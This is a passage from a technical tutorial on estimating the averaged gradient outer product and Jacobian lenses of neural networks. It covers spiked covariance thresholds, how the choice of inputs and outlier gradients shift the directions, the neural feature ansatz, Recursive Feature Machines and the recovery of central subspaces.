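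Now suppose there is one real direction, along which the gradients have variance 11 instead of 1. Its eigenvalue in Ĉ is about 22.3, which is above the noise but about twice the true value. The estimated direction is about 48 degrees from the true one (a cosine of about 0.67).

| Gradients | Top eigenvalue from noise alone | Eigenvalue of the real direction (true value 11) | Cosine with the true direction |
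|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 123.6 | Hidden in the noise | 0 |
| 161 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 0.67 |
| 803 | 8.7 | 15.2 | 0.83 |
| 3,072 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 0.95 |
| 30,720 | 1.7 | 11.1 | 0.99 |

The second and fourth rows correspond to the two ends of the rule's range. The effective rank here is 280, so the rough estimate above gives a cosine of 0.72 for 300 gradients.

### The spiked covariance formulas

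The numbers in the table come from the spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have variance above 1 and the rest have variance 1. Let ℓ be the variance along one of the high-variance directions, called a "spike", and let γ = d/N. There are two cases as d and N grow with γ fixed.

| | If ℓ > 1 + √γ | If ℓ ≤ 1 + √γ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample eigenvalue | ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1) | (1 + √γ)² |
| Squared cosine | (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²)/(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)) | 0 |

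Below the threshold, the top eigenvector of Ĉ carries essentially no information about the true direction. With 300 gradients in 3,072 dimensions, the threshold is 4.2, so a direction four times as sensitive as all the others would go undetected. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) gives the same threshold as a critical ratio, d/N = (ℓ − 1)². Detecting a variance of 4 therefore takes more than 341 gradients, and a variance of 11 takes more than 30.

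Several papers established these results under different assumptions:

- Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the threshold for the largest eigenvalue. They assumed complex normal data and at least as many samples as dimensions, and only conjectured that real data have the same threshold.
- Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the eigenvalue limits for real and complex data, normal or not, and for any ratio of d to N. They required finite fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails.
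- Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, showed that the eigenvectors have a threshold too, for real normal data with fewer dimensions than samples.
- Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices*, extended the theory to backgrounds with almost any spectrum, as long as the strong directions are in random position relative to the background's eigenvectors. They worked out the squared cosine above for d < N.

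The example has ten times as many dimensions as samples, so it needs the version that holds for any ratio of dimensions to samples, given in Johnstone and Yang (2018), *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models with non-Gaussian data*. They assume that the parts of the data along the strong directions are independent of the rest, and that the rest has independent entries with equal variances.

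Limits of this kind are useful even at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, with variances of 3 and 4 along two directions. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67, and one simulation with normal data gave 5.85 and 6.40.

The threshold disappears when N grows much faster than d. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), every spike then separates from the noise. With a million images the size of CIFAR-10's, d/N would be 0.003 and the threshold 1.06, which is close to this case.

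Gradients of a real network violate the model in several ways. Their background variances are unequal, and their lengths vary. *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors of High-dimensional Generalized Spiked Covariance Model* (2024) addresses unequal background variances. If one of the 300 gradients is ten times as long as the others, it alone gives Ĉ an eigenvalue of at least 1,024, and the top eigenvector points almost exactly along it. Holodnak and colleagues suggest that sampling some inputs more often and reweighting them could help with uneven gradients, but they don't know how to do this efficiently. The formulas are therefore better for showing how badly an estimate can fail than for computing the error of a particular estimate.

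### Checking a direction with new gradients

Measuring the sensitivity on gradients that were not used to find the direction removes the upward bias. For an estimated direction v, the average of (∇f · v)² over new inputs is an unbiased estimate of vᵀCv. This average would be about 1 instead of 17.6 in the example without structure, and 1 + 10 × 0.67², or about 5.4, instead of 22.3 in the example with a real direction. If the gradients are normal, 200 new ones are enough to estimate it to within about 10 per cent.

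One can also estimate the top direction twice, from two separate sets of inputs. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the cosine between the estimates is about the product of their cosines with the true direction. Two sets of 300 gradients would give about 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44 in the example with a real direction, and typically about 0.02 in the one without. The square root of the observed cosine therefore estimates each estimate's cosine with the true direction.

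The bootstrap is less dependable here. Each resample draws 300 gradients with replacement from the original 300, and some gradient almost always appears at least four times. In the example without structure, that gradient alone raises the top eigenvalue to at least 4 × 3,072/300, or about 41. Nearly the entire bootstrap range would therefore lie above 41, although the true eigenvalue is 1. The subspace distances would still indicate a problem, because the top direction changes as different gradients are repeated in each resample.

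### Sketching when C is too large to store

The earlier method of working with the N-by-N matrix of dot products between gradients avoids storing C, but it becomes impractical when N is also large. A randomised sketch needs only a small multiple of d numbers:

1. Draw s random directions as the columns of a matrix Ω, where s is somewhat larger than the number of eigenvectors wanted.
2. For each input, compute the gradient g and add g(gᵀΩ)/N to a running total Y. After the last input, Y equals ĈΩ.
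3. Make the columns of Y perpendicular and of length 1, and call the result Q.
4. Go through the inputs again and average the s-by-s matrices (Qᵀg)(Qᵀg)ᵀ. Multiplying the eigenvectors of this average by Q gives the approximate eigenvectors of Ĉ.

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph and s = 20, Y has about 3 million entries. The sketch works well when the eigenvalues of Ĉ fall quickly. If they don't, one can repeat steps 2 and 3 with Q in place of Ω, which is the subspace iteration described earlier.

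A sketch approximates Ĉ, not C. Constantine and Gleich mention randomised methods of this kind but note that they would require products with C itself, which nobody can compute exactly. The distance from the sketched subspace to the true one is at most the sketching error plus the sampling error. Using more random directions or more passes over the same inputs reduces only the sketching error. With 300 gradients and one real direction of variance 11, even an exact eigenvector of Ĉ is 48 degrees from the true direction, so refining the sketch would not help.

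A different kind of sketch saves function evaluations when gradients are unavailable, for example when users can run a model but not differentiate it. Estimating a full gradient by finite differences takes d + 1 runs per input. Constantine, Eftekhari and Wakin (2015), in *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching*, instead measured the slope along a small number q of random directions, chosen anew for each input, which takes q + 1 runs.

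They tried two ways of combining the measurements. One projects each gradient onto the space spanned by its q random directions and averages the outer products of these projections. Averaged over all possible random directions, the result is a multiple of C plus a multiple of the identity matrix, because all directions perpendicular to a gradient are equivalent. This average has the same eigenvectors as C but different eigenvalues. The other method fits a low-rank matrix of gradients to all the measurements by alternating between two least-squares problems.

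The low-rank method did better in both tests. On a quadratic function with ten inputs, its advantage appeared once q exceeded the assumed rank of 4. On a simulation with 100 inputs and one dominant direction, its error fell sharply only when q exceeded 50, so it saved at most about half of the runs.

Both tests used the eigenvectors of Ĉ, computed from 200 and 300 full gradients, as the correct answer. The reported errors therefore include only what was lost by sketching. They exclude the error from having too few inputs, which could be large even where the sketch was nearly perfect.

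## How the choice of inputs changes the directions

As the number of gradients grows, the estimate Ĉ approaches C, but C depends on the distribution the inputs come from. If that distribution is wrong, sampling more inputs from it makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The mean Jacobian also depends on the input distribution.

In the function f = tanh(5x₁) + x₂, the tanh term rises steeply from −1 to 1 around x₁ = 0 and is nearly flat elsewhere. The derivative in x₂ is always 1, while the derivative in x₁ is 5/cosh²(5x₁). At x₁ = 0 the squared derivatives are 25 and 1, so the gradient points almost along x₁. At x₁ = 1 the squared derivative in x₁ is 0.0000008, so the gradient points almost exactly along x₂. If all the sampled inputs lie close to x₁ = 1, x₁ will seem irrelevant no matter how many samples are used.

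Grey and Constantine (2017), in *Active Subspaces of Airfoil Shape Parameterizations*, call the input distribution a modelling choice. They say that different distributions give different active subspaces for the same function and that there is no general recipe for choosing one. If data on the inputs exist, the distribution should be consistent with them. For a neural network, several distributions can meet this condition.

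### Training data, test data, single classes and noise

Training and test images can give different directions when the output is a probability. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, and the softmax output responds less to changes in the logits when the network is confident. For the same J, two-class probabilities respond 250 times more weakly at 0.999 than at 0.5. C squares the response, so one image at 0.5 counts as much as about 62,600 images at 0.999. Test sets usually contain more images near 0.5, and these can determine most of C. Using logits as the output avoids this effect.

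Averaging over a single class shows what the network is sensitive to on that class. If class k supplies a share πₖ of the inputs and Cₖ is the average over that class, then

C = π₁C₁ + π₂C₂ + …

C weights each class's matrix by its share of the images, so a class with 1 per cent of the images contributes its matrix with the eigenvalues scaled to a hundredth. Pooling can also hide directions that are clear within each class. If C₁ = [[9, 0], [0, 1]] and C₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 9]], equal shares give 5 times the identity matrix, which has no top direction. Ostrow and colleagues give a more general example for the mean Jacobian, in which every input's Jacobian has the same steeply falling singular values along the same set of directions, but in a random order. As the number of inputs grows, the singular values of the mean all become equal.

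Random noise shows how the network behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Using noise as input can change how networks compare, as it did for MAE and Barlow Twins in Chung and Kim's measurements.

### A cloud around one input

Another option is to sample around a single input x, for example by adding normal noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate. The table shows the result for the tanh example with samples centred on x₁ = 1.

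| Standard deviation s | Mean squared derivative in x₁ | Top eigenvector of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000006 | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | (0.55, 0.84) |
| 1 | 1.61 | (0.88, 0.48) |
| 3 | 0.84 | (0.59, 0.81) |
| 10 | 0.26 | (0.11, 0.99) |

A narrow cloud of inputs stays on the flat part of the tanh, so its top direction matches the local one. A wider cloud reaches the steep part around zero, and the top direction turns towards x₁. A very wide cloud has few points on the steep part, so the top direction turns back towards x₂.

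For narrow clouds, a short calculation shows how the width enters. If f is quadratic near x, with gradient g and Hessian H, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ. The noise averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

C = ggᵀ + s²H².

The first term gives the result for x alone, and the second adds the directions of strong curvature. For the earlier function f = 10x₁ + x₂², a cloud around the origin gives C = [[100, 0], [0, 4s²]], so f is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁ when s exceeds 5. In a ReLU network, a cloud that lies entirely within one linear region gives exactly the same directions as its centre.

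In high dimensions, most samples in a cloud lie much farther from its centre than the standard deviation of each coordinate. Adding noise with s = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image moves it about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5 from the original. Almost no sample lies much closer, so the average over the cloud gives little information about the image's immediate neighbourhood.

### Near the training data and away from it

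Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network can be much less sensitive near its training data than elsewhere. They trained a fully connected network until it classified every MNIST training image correctly. Then they measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities as they moved the input around three kinds of ellipse: a random one, one through three training digits of different classes, and one through three of the same class.

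The Jacobian norm was roughly uniform along random ellipses but dropped sharply near the training digits. The network was more sensitive between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. The softmax could explain part of the drop, because it flattens the probabilities wherever the network is confident. But the softmax doesn't affect how often hidden units switch between their linear pieces, and these switches were also rarer near the training digits.

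They also trained thousands of networks on several image collections. Networks with smaller norms on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. The test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, although some misclassified images had extremely small norms.

These measurements concern the size of the Jacobian, which can change while its top direction stays the same. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) compared the directions in DINOv2-S, a small image encoder. The input is the 384-number vector for one image patch after the first block, and the output is the encoder's final summary vector. They averaged JᵀJ over the patches of 100 photographs and kept the top 64 eigenvectors, which they used to predict how different two images look to people.

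Refitting with new crops and new random vectors for the reverse passes gave a subspace that overlapped the original by 0.962, where 1 means identical. Subspaces fitted to a single photograph had a median overlap of 0.72 with the original. This lower overlap could come mostly from estimation error, rather than from each photograph having its own sensitive directions, because two fits to the same photograph by different methods overlapped by only 0.69.

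### Inputs with large gradients

Each input's weight in C is the squared length of its gradient. A gradient ten times as long as the others counts a hundred times as much, so a few outliers can determine the top eigenvector.

The most sensitive directions can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* averages JᵀJ over 8,000 simulated events to find the input directions that most affect the model's direction head. The top axis accounts for 98 per cent of the total squared sensitivity, but its share for a single event has a median of 0 per cent and a mean of 14.9 per cent.

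These figures are compatible because most events have very small Jacobians. Suppose each of 100 events has only one singular value, which is 10 along the axis for 15 events and 0.6 perpendicular to it for the other 85. The axis then accounts for 1,500 of the 1,531 units of squared sensitivity, or 98 per cent, although it is irrelevant to 85 of the events.

The study also trained an uncertainty head, which predicts the size of the direction head's error from the same activation. This head's top axis accounts for 78 per cent of the total sensitivity and a median of 77 per cent of the sensitivity for individual events. Reporting both figures shows whether most inputs share a direction or a minority determines it.

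The large weights are appropriate if the aim is to predict the mean squared change in the output, since inputs with steep gradients do contribute most of it. To describe typical inputs, one needs a different average. Suppose 99 inputs have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 20):

| Method | Resulting matrix | Top direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [[0.99, 0], [0, 4]] | (0, 1) |
| Mean after scaling every gradient to length 1 | [[0.99, 0], [0, 0.01]] | (1, 0) |
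| Mean after removing the longest 1 per cent | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) |
| Median of each entry | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) |

All three alternatives recover the direction that 99 inputs share, but each has a drawback.

Normalising gives an input with almost no gradient the same weight as any other. When the network has several outputs, one can divide each JᵀJ by the sum of its eigenvalues. Then vᵀCv is the mean share of an input's sensitivity that lies along v. For the top axis of the neutrino model's direction head, this would be 14.9 per cent instead of 98 per cent.

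Trimming the longest gradients changes the sampling distribution. If those gradients come mostly from misclassified images, as Novak and colleagues found for the highest norms, trimming removes many of the network's mistakes from the average.

The median ignores effects that occur in fewer than half of the inputs. Taking the median of each entry of the gradient outer products separately can also produce a matrix that is not the average outer product of any set of gradients. For the gradients (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 0), the result is [[1, 3], [3, 1]], which has an eigenvalue of −2. The eigenvalues of an average outer product are mean squared derivatives, so they cannot be negative.

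A better way to use medians is to divide the inputs into groups, compute Ĉ for each group, and take the geometric median of these estimates, which is the matrix with the smallest total distance to them. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to noisy gradients, using three independent estimates. The median can be far off only if at least two of the three estimates are. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a large error, the chance that two or more do is 0.7 per cent. The geometric median is a weighted average of the group matrices, so it has no negative eigenvalues. But if rare inputs contribute most of C, most groups may contain none of them, and the method will underestimate their effect.

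### How much text the Jacobian lens needs

The Jacobian lens averages J instead of JᵀJ, so a Jacobian ten times as large counts ten times as much rather than a hundred times. Outliers can still affect the average. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians of individual samples are sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, so they tested how the lens depends on the averaging method and on the text.

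By default, the method uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. It averages over positions within each sequence, then over sequences. It pairs each position with itself and every later position, so the first token enters 128 pairs and the last only one.

Several methods could limit the influence of outliers. Within a sequence, one can leave out the first few positions and any where the residual stream vector has an unusually large norm. Across sequences, one can take the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, or exclude sequences whose Jacobian has an unusually large Frobenius norm.

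Five versions of the lens, each computed with both means and medians, gave similar results on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using the mean and differentiating the second-to-last layer recovered intermediate concepts slightly better. Holding the attention patterns fixed sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.

The number of sequences mattered surprisingly little. In tests with 1 to 1,000 sequences, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten, and more text brought only modest gains. Ten sequences contain 1,280 positions, and each contributes a full matrix, though positions in the same text are not independent. Restricting the text brought no meaningful improvement, for example by leaving out the first several tokens of each sequence or positions where the next token was not a letter or number.

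These comparisons use the two tests described earlier, which check whether the lens's top words include a known intermediate concept and how much the model's output changes when the concept's direction is removed. Neither test measures the stability of individual singular vectors, which can change a lot while the lens's words stay the same. For example, if J̄ is the earlier matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0.98]], an error of 0.02 in both off-diagonal entries turns the top singular vector by 32 degrees but moves J̄h by only 2 per cent of the length of the activation h. Ten sequences might therefore be enough to read words from activations but too few to rank directions.

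Other researchers have used different amounts of text. Ostrow and colleagues used 512 Wikipedia articles and skipped the first 16 tokens of each, because some of those tokens attract a lot of attention and so have unusual activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lens fitted on a base model with 616 sequences and applies it unchanged to later versions of the model. This assumes that the additional training barely changed the average Jacobian.

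### Replication on separate inputs

One can test whether a direction is stable by splitting the inputs into two independent sets, computing the direction on each, and measuring the angle between the results. In the neutrino study, a direction is kept only if it recurs on an independent split. The top axis differed between splits by 5.6 degrees for the direction head and 0.4 degrees for the uncertainty head. Two random directions in 256 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. If the errors in the two splits are unrelated, each estimate of the direction head's axis is about 4 degrees from the true axis.

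That axis is also the one with a median share of 0 per cent for a single event. An eigenvector of C that replicates is well estimated but may still describe only a minority of inputs.

The two sets must be independent for the test to work, so all the crops of one photograph, or all the positions in one text, belong in the same set. *RB-LDC* (2026), which estimates averaged JᵀJ from reverse passes with random output vectors, suggests comparing estimates from separate subsets of these vectors. If both subsets use the same inputs, the comparison measures the error from the random vectors but not the error from having too few inputs.

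Checking whether a sample came from an unsuitable distribution requires comparing fits on different distributions, with refits on the same distribution as a baseline, because splitting the sample can't reveal a problem with all of it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sparse Readout Prism* by fitting Jacobian lenses to text in different languages. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, even though they received identical activations. Refits in the same language differed for at most 10 per cent of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and German lenses differed for up to 87 per cent.

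In some of these disagreements, the lenses' top tokens may be different words for the same concept. He et al. broke down the token scores into features that several tokens can share. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same feature contributed most to the top tokens of both the English and German lenses on 81 per cent of prompts. For the English and Chinese lenses in Ministral-3-8B, the figure was up to 78 per cent.

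Scores that combine many lens readings may be less affected by the choice of text. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) reports that changing the text used to fit the lens hardly changed the ranking given by one such score, with rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990. The effect on the singular vectors of the mean Jacobian is less clear. Ostrow and colleagues studied these vectors in four language models but fitted their lenses to only one data set, which they list as a limitation.

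## Whether the directions describe the network or the data

The top eigenvectors of C, the averaged gradient outer product (AGOP), are the input directions that a trained network responds to most. Exact gradients are enough to find these directions, but people often want to know which inputs matter in the process that produced the training data. The eigenvectors show this only if the network has learned how the output of that process depends on its inputs.

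The directions can describe a network correctly without showing which part of the input defines the label. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick. It was right on 90.8 per cent of test images, but the diagonal of C, which gives each pixel's mean squared derivative, highlighted the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 per cent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 per cent, to slightly above chance. C had correctly shown that this network relied on the eyes, presumably because the network had learned that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

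More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose the labels come from f* = x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. Then every function ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits perfectly, and its gradient is (a, 1 − a). The examples don't determine a, so its value depends on the training procedure.

### A good fit with the wrong directions

The directions can be wrong even if the inputs vary independently and the predictions are nearly perfect. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example

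f* = cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂,

where x₁ is uniformly distributed between −π and π. The simple model f = x₂ is never wrong by more than 1/n. For n = 100, its error is at most 0.01, but the two functions have very different matrices:

| Function | C | Top direction |
|---|---|---|
| Target f* | [[5000, 0], [0, 1]] | (1, 0) |
| Model f = x₂ | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | (0, 1) |

A network can predict well but have the wrong C if it misses tiny, rapid oscillations that dominate the target's derivatives, as in the earlier sine example. Conversely, f* plus a large constant has exactly the right C but predicts terribly. Test accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a network's C resembles the target's.

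### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes a network's weights reflect its own sensitivities. If W is a layer's weight matrix, its Gram matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer's units weight each input and how similarly they weight each pair of inputs. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is a working assumption) states that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ C,

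where C treats the layer's input as x and the rest of the network as f.

The earlier formula for index models accounts for part of this. For f(x) = g(Wx), it gives

C = WᵀKW, with K = E[∇g ∇gᵀ].

If the gradients at the layer's units are uncorrelated and equally large on average, K is a multiple of the identity matrix and the ansatz holds exactly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide ReLU networks whose later layers have random weights. Their theorem holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not, so it explains why the two matrices would match but not which directions training selects.

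To test the ansatz, they treated each matrix as a list of numbers and computed the correlation between the lists. For four tasks on photographs of celebrities, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97, and the top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85 after they subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones.

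A high correlation between two matrices mostly reflects their largest entries. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.99, although their second eigenvectors are perpendicular. The reported correlations are therefore much stronger evidence of agreement about the strongest directions than about the weaker ones.

### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

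The original statement makes WᵀW proportional to C itself. Later work allows a power of C, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root. Networks without activation functions show where the power comes from. With two layers, J = W₂W₁. Suppose the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Then

C = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of C. Tansley and colleagues extend the argument to L layers, for which W₁ᵀW₁ = C^(1/L). If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removes the imbalance exponentially fast.

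Taking a power leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but shrinks the ratios between eigenvalues. If one direction's eigenvalue in C is 10,000 times another's, the ratio in W₁ᵀW₁ is 100 for two layers and only 6.3 for five. Estimating sensitivities from the first-layer weights would then greatly understate how much the top direction dominates.

With activation functions, the ansatz can fail completely. Tansley and colleagues take f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network with two hidden units can represent this function exactly using W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so

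WᵀW = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and C = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]].

The top eigenvector of C is (1, 1)/√2, while the eigenvalues of WᵀW are all equal, so WᵀW is a multiple of the identity and not proportional to any power of C. Adding a third hidden unit with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero leaves the function and C unchanged, but WᵀW becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which is exactly proportional to C. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on a unit that has no effect on the network's output.

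In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) attribute the correlation to alignment between the left singular vectors of W and the gradients with respect to the layer's pre-activations. If those singular vectors are also eigenvectors of K, then WᵀW and C have the same eigenvectors, though not necessarily in the same order by eigenvalue.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative for networks trained with weight decay of strength λ. When training has converged, the pull of the loss on W exactly cancels the pull of weight decay. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

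λWᵀW = −average of (∇ₕ loss) hᵀ,

where h is the layer's input for one training example. The right-hand side contains the inputs themselves and the gradient of the loss, while C contains only gradients of the output. The weights can therefore resemble C without being determined by it. For a differentiable network, computing C directly avoids the question.

### Recursive Feature Machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also turned the ansatz into a learning algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It builds on kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. An ordinary kernel treats all directions alike. An RFM measures the squared distance between inputs x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and learns M in a loop:

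1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression using the current M.
3. Compute C for the fitted function at the training inputs.
4. Replace M with C and return to step 2.

Each round stretches the input space along the directions that affected the previous round's prediction. On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 for the same kernel when M was not learned and 79.4 for neural networks. The RFMs took 40 minutes of computing, while the neural networks took five hours. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M correlated above 0.99 with that of a neural network's first-layer Gram matrix. According to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026), researchers have since used RFMs to monitor and steer AI models.

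The loop strengthens whatever the fitted function uses, whether or not the user intended it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to photographs of planes and trucks, with a colour that indicated the class. Repeating the loop raised test accuracy from 55.8 to 100 per cent because M concentrated on the star. The loop also can't recover a direction v that the first fit is insensitive to. If Cv = 0, the next kernel ignores differences along v, and no later fit can depend on them.

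Similar features don't guarantee similar predictions either. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that RFMs did much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks with mislabelled, unbalanced or awkwardly encoded data. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

### Finding the subspace before predicting well

A model that predicts poorly can still reveal the directions on which the target depends. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the first fit of a recursive feature machine (RFM). The target is f*(x) = h(Ux), where h is a polynomial and U has r orthonormal rows. These rows span the central subspace, the smallest subspace on which the target depends. Each of the d coordinates of x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the labels contain random noise.

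Because xᵢ² = 1 for such inputs, every polynomial reduces to a sum of products of different coordinates. There are d possible terms of degree one, about d²/2 of degree two, and about d^p/p! of degree p. With d^(p+δ) samples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel regression can learn the part of the target up to degree p but not the rest. The fitted function's C is then close to the C of that low-degree part. If the low-degree part involves every relevant direction, the top r eigenvectors of C recover the central subspace.

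One of their test functions is

h = z₁ + (z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3)/√24,

where z₁ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The linear and quartic parts each contribute about half of the variance. Accurate prediction by kernel regression requires on the order of d⁴ samples, or 100 million for d = 100. But the linear part already reveals the direction, so the theorem requires only d^(1+δ), which is 1,000 for δ = 0.5. At that stage about half of the variance is still unexplained.

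The condition on the low-degree part is essential. If the quartic term depended on a second direction, z₂, instead of z₁, the linear part would depend only on z₁. The theorem would then guarantee recovery of both directions only with more than d⁴ samples, even though each direction contributes half of the variance.

The theorem also assumes that r and the degree of h stay fixed as d grows, that the kernel is suitably smooth, and that no single input carries too much of the central subspace. The last assumption rules out cases such as z₁ = x₁. Because x₁ is always ±1, z₁² would then always be 1, and a target that depended only on z₁² would be constant.

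The theorem also guarantees little at moderate sizes. Its error bound includes the terms d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2), each multiplied by an unspecified constant. For d = 100, the two powers sum to at least 0.63 for any δ, so the argument for practical use depends on the experiments.

Those experiments used 100 inputs, one or two relevant directions, and labels with little noise. As the sample grew, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the test error was still relatively large. Repeating the RFM loop improved both substantially. Zhu and colleagues also tried relevant directions that each involved only about four inputs, which violates the assumption about single inputs. They concluded that recovery seems to work more broadly than the theorem guarantees.

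They also explain why the loop helps. They add a small multiple η of the identity to C before using it as M, so that no direction disappears. If every relevant direction has a mean squared derivative of at least κ in the low-degree part, the next kernel stretches those directions by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the others. The next fit can therefore use less of its data on irrelevant inputs. They only conjecture how much data this saves.

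Neural networks can show the same separation during training. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) proves that, for certain targets, the leading eigenvectors of C can align with the relevant subspace while the loss stays almost constant. In one experiment, the target was the product of x₂ and a smooth function of x₁. Over 50 random starts, the average squared cosine for the worst-recovered direction rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in 200 updates, with the loss still near its initial value. When Kumar refitted the output weights to predict the target from the hidden units, the error was 0.829 before training and 0.455 after the 200 updates, so the hidden units had gained information that the network's own output was not yet using. The theorems assume gradients averaged over the whole input distribution, which amounts to unlimited data, so they don't show how many samples are needed.

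### A purely quadratic target

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. The inputs are independent standard normals, the target is a quadratic function of a few directions, and the kernel contains only quadratic terms. The fitted function has the form ½xᵀQx plus a constant, so C = Q². The share of C's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) that lies in the relevant subspace tends to zero if the number of samples grows no faster than d^(2−δ) for some δ > 0.

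This happens because Q has about d²/2 separate entries, each with some sampling noise. For a target with variance 1 and n samples, the sum of the squared noise entries is about d²/(2n) times the sum for the true matrix. For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000 this ratio is 50, so only about 2 per cent of the trace belongs to the relevant subspace.

The top eigenvector can still be right when the relevant directions account for little of the trace. If C has an eigenvalue of 100 along the one relevant direction and 9,999 eigenvalues of 1 along the others, the relevant direction accounts for about 1 per cent of the trace, but the top eigenvector is exactly right. Noise in Q behaves in much the same way, because it spreads over all d directions. In the example with a million samples and a single relevant direction, the noise adds an average of 50/10,000 = 0.005 to each eigenvalue of Q², compared with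 about 1 from the signal. The largest noise eigenvalues are several times that average, but the signal is still dozens of times larger.

Dandi and colleagues' own results prove that, in one case, C = Q² has the correct top eigenvectors even as its relevant share of the trace vanishes. They show that the top r eigenvectors of a label-weighted average of xxᵀ, ranked by absolute eigenvalue, recover the relevant subspace once n is much larger than d log d. Their result about the trace holds for any penalty on large coefficients in the kernel regression. If this penalty is very strong, the weight of each training example becomes proportional to its label, and Q becomes a multiple of that same average, apart from a negligible multiple of the identity, so C has the same top eigenvectors. For weaker penalties, the paper bounds the total size of the remaining error but not its largest eigenvalue,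 so its results don't determine the top eigenvectors.

The two papers also cover different sample sizes. Zhu and colleagues' theorem applies to a purely quadratic target only above d² samples, because such a target has no linear part. The bottleneck that Dandi and colleagues describe ends at d² samples.

| Target | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plus quartic in z₁ | d^1.5 | Top eigenvector correct, prediction poor |
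| Quadratic in z₁ | d^1.5 | Relevant share of the trace tends to zero, but the top eigenvector can be correct |
| Quadratic in z₁ | d^2.5 | Top eigenvector correct, prediction good |

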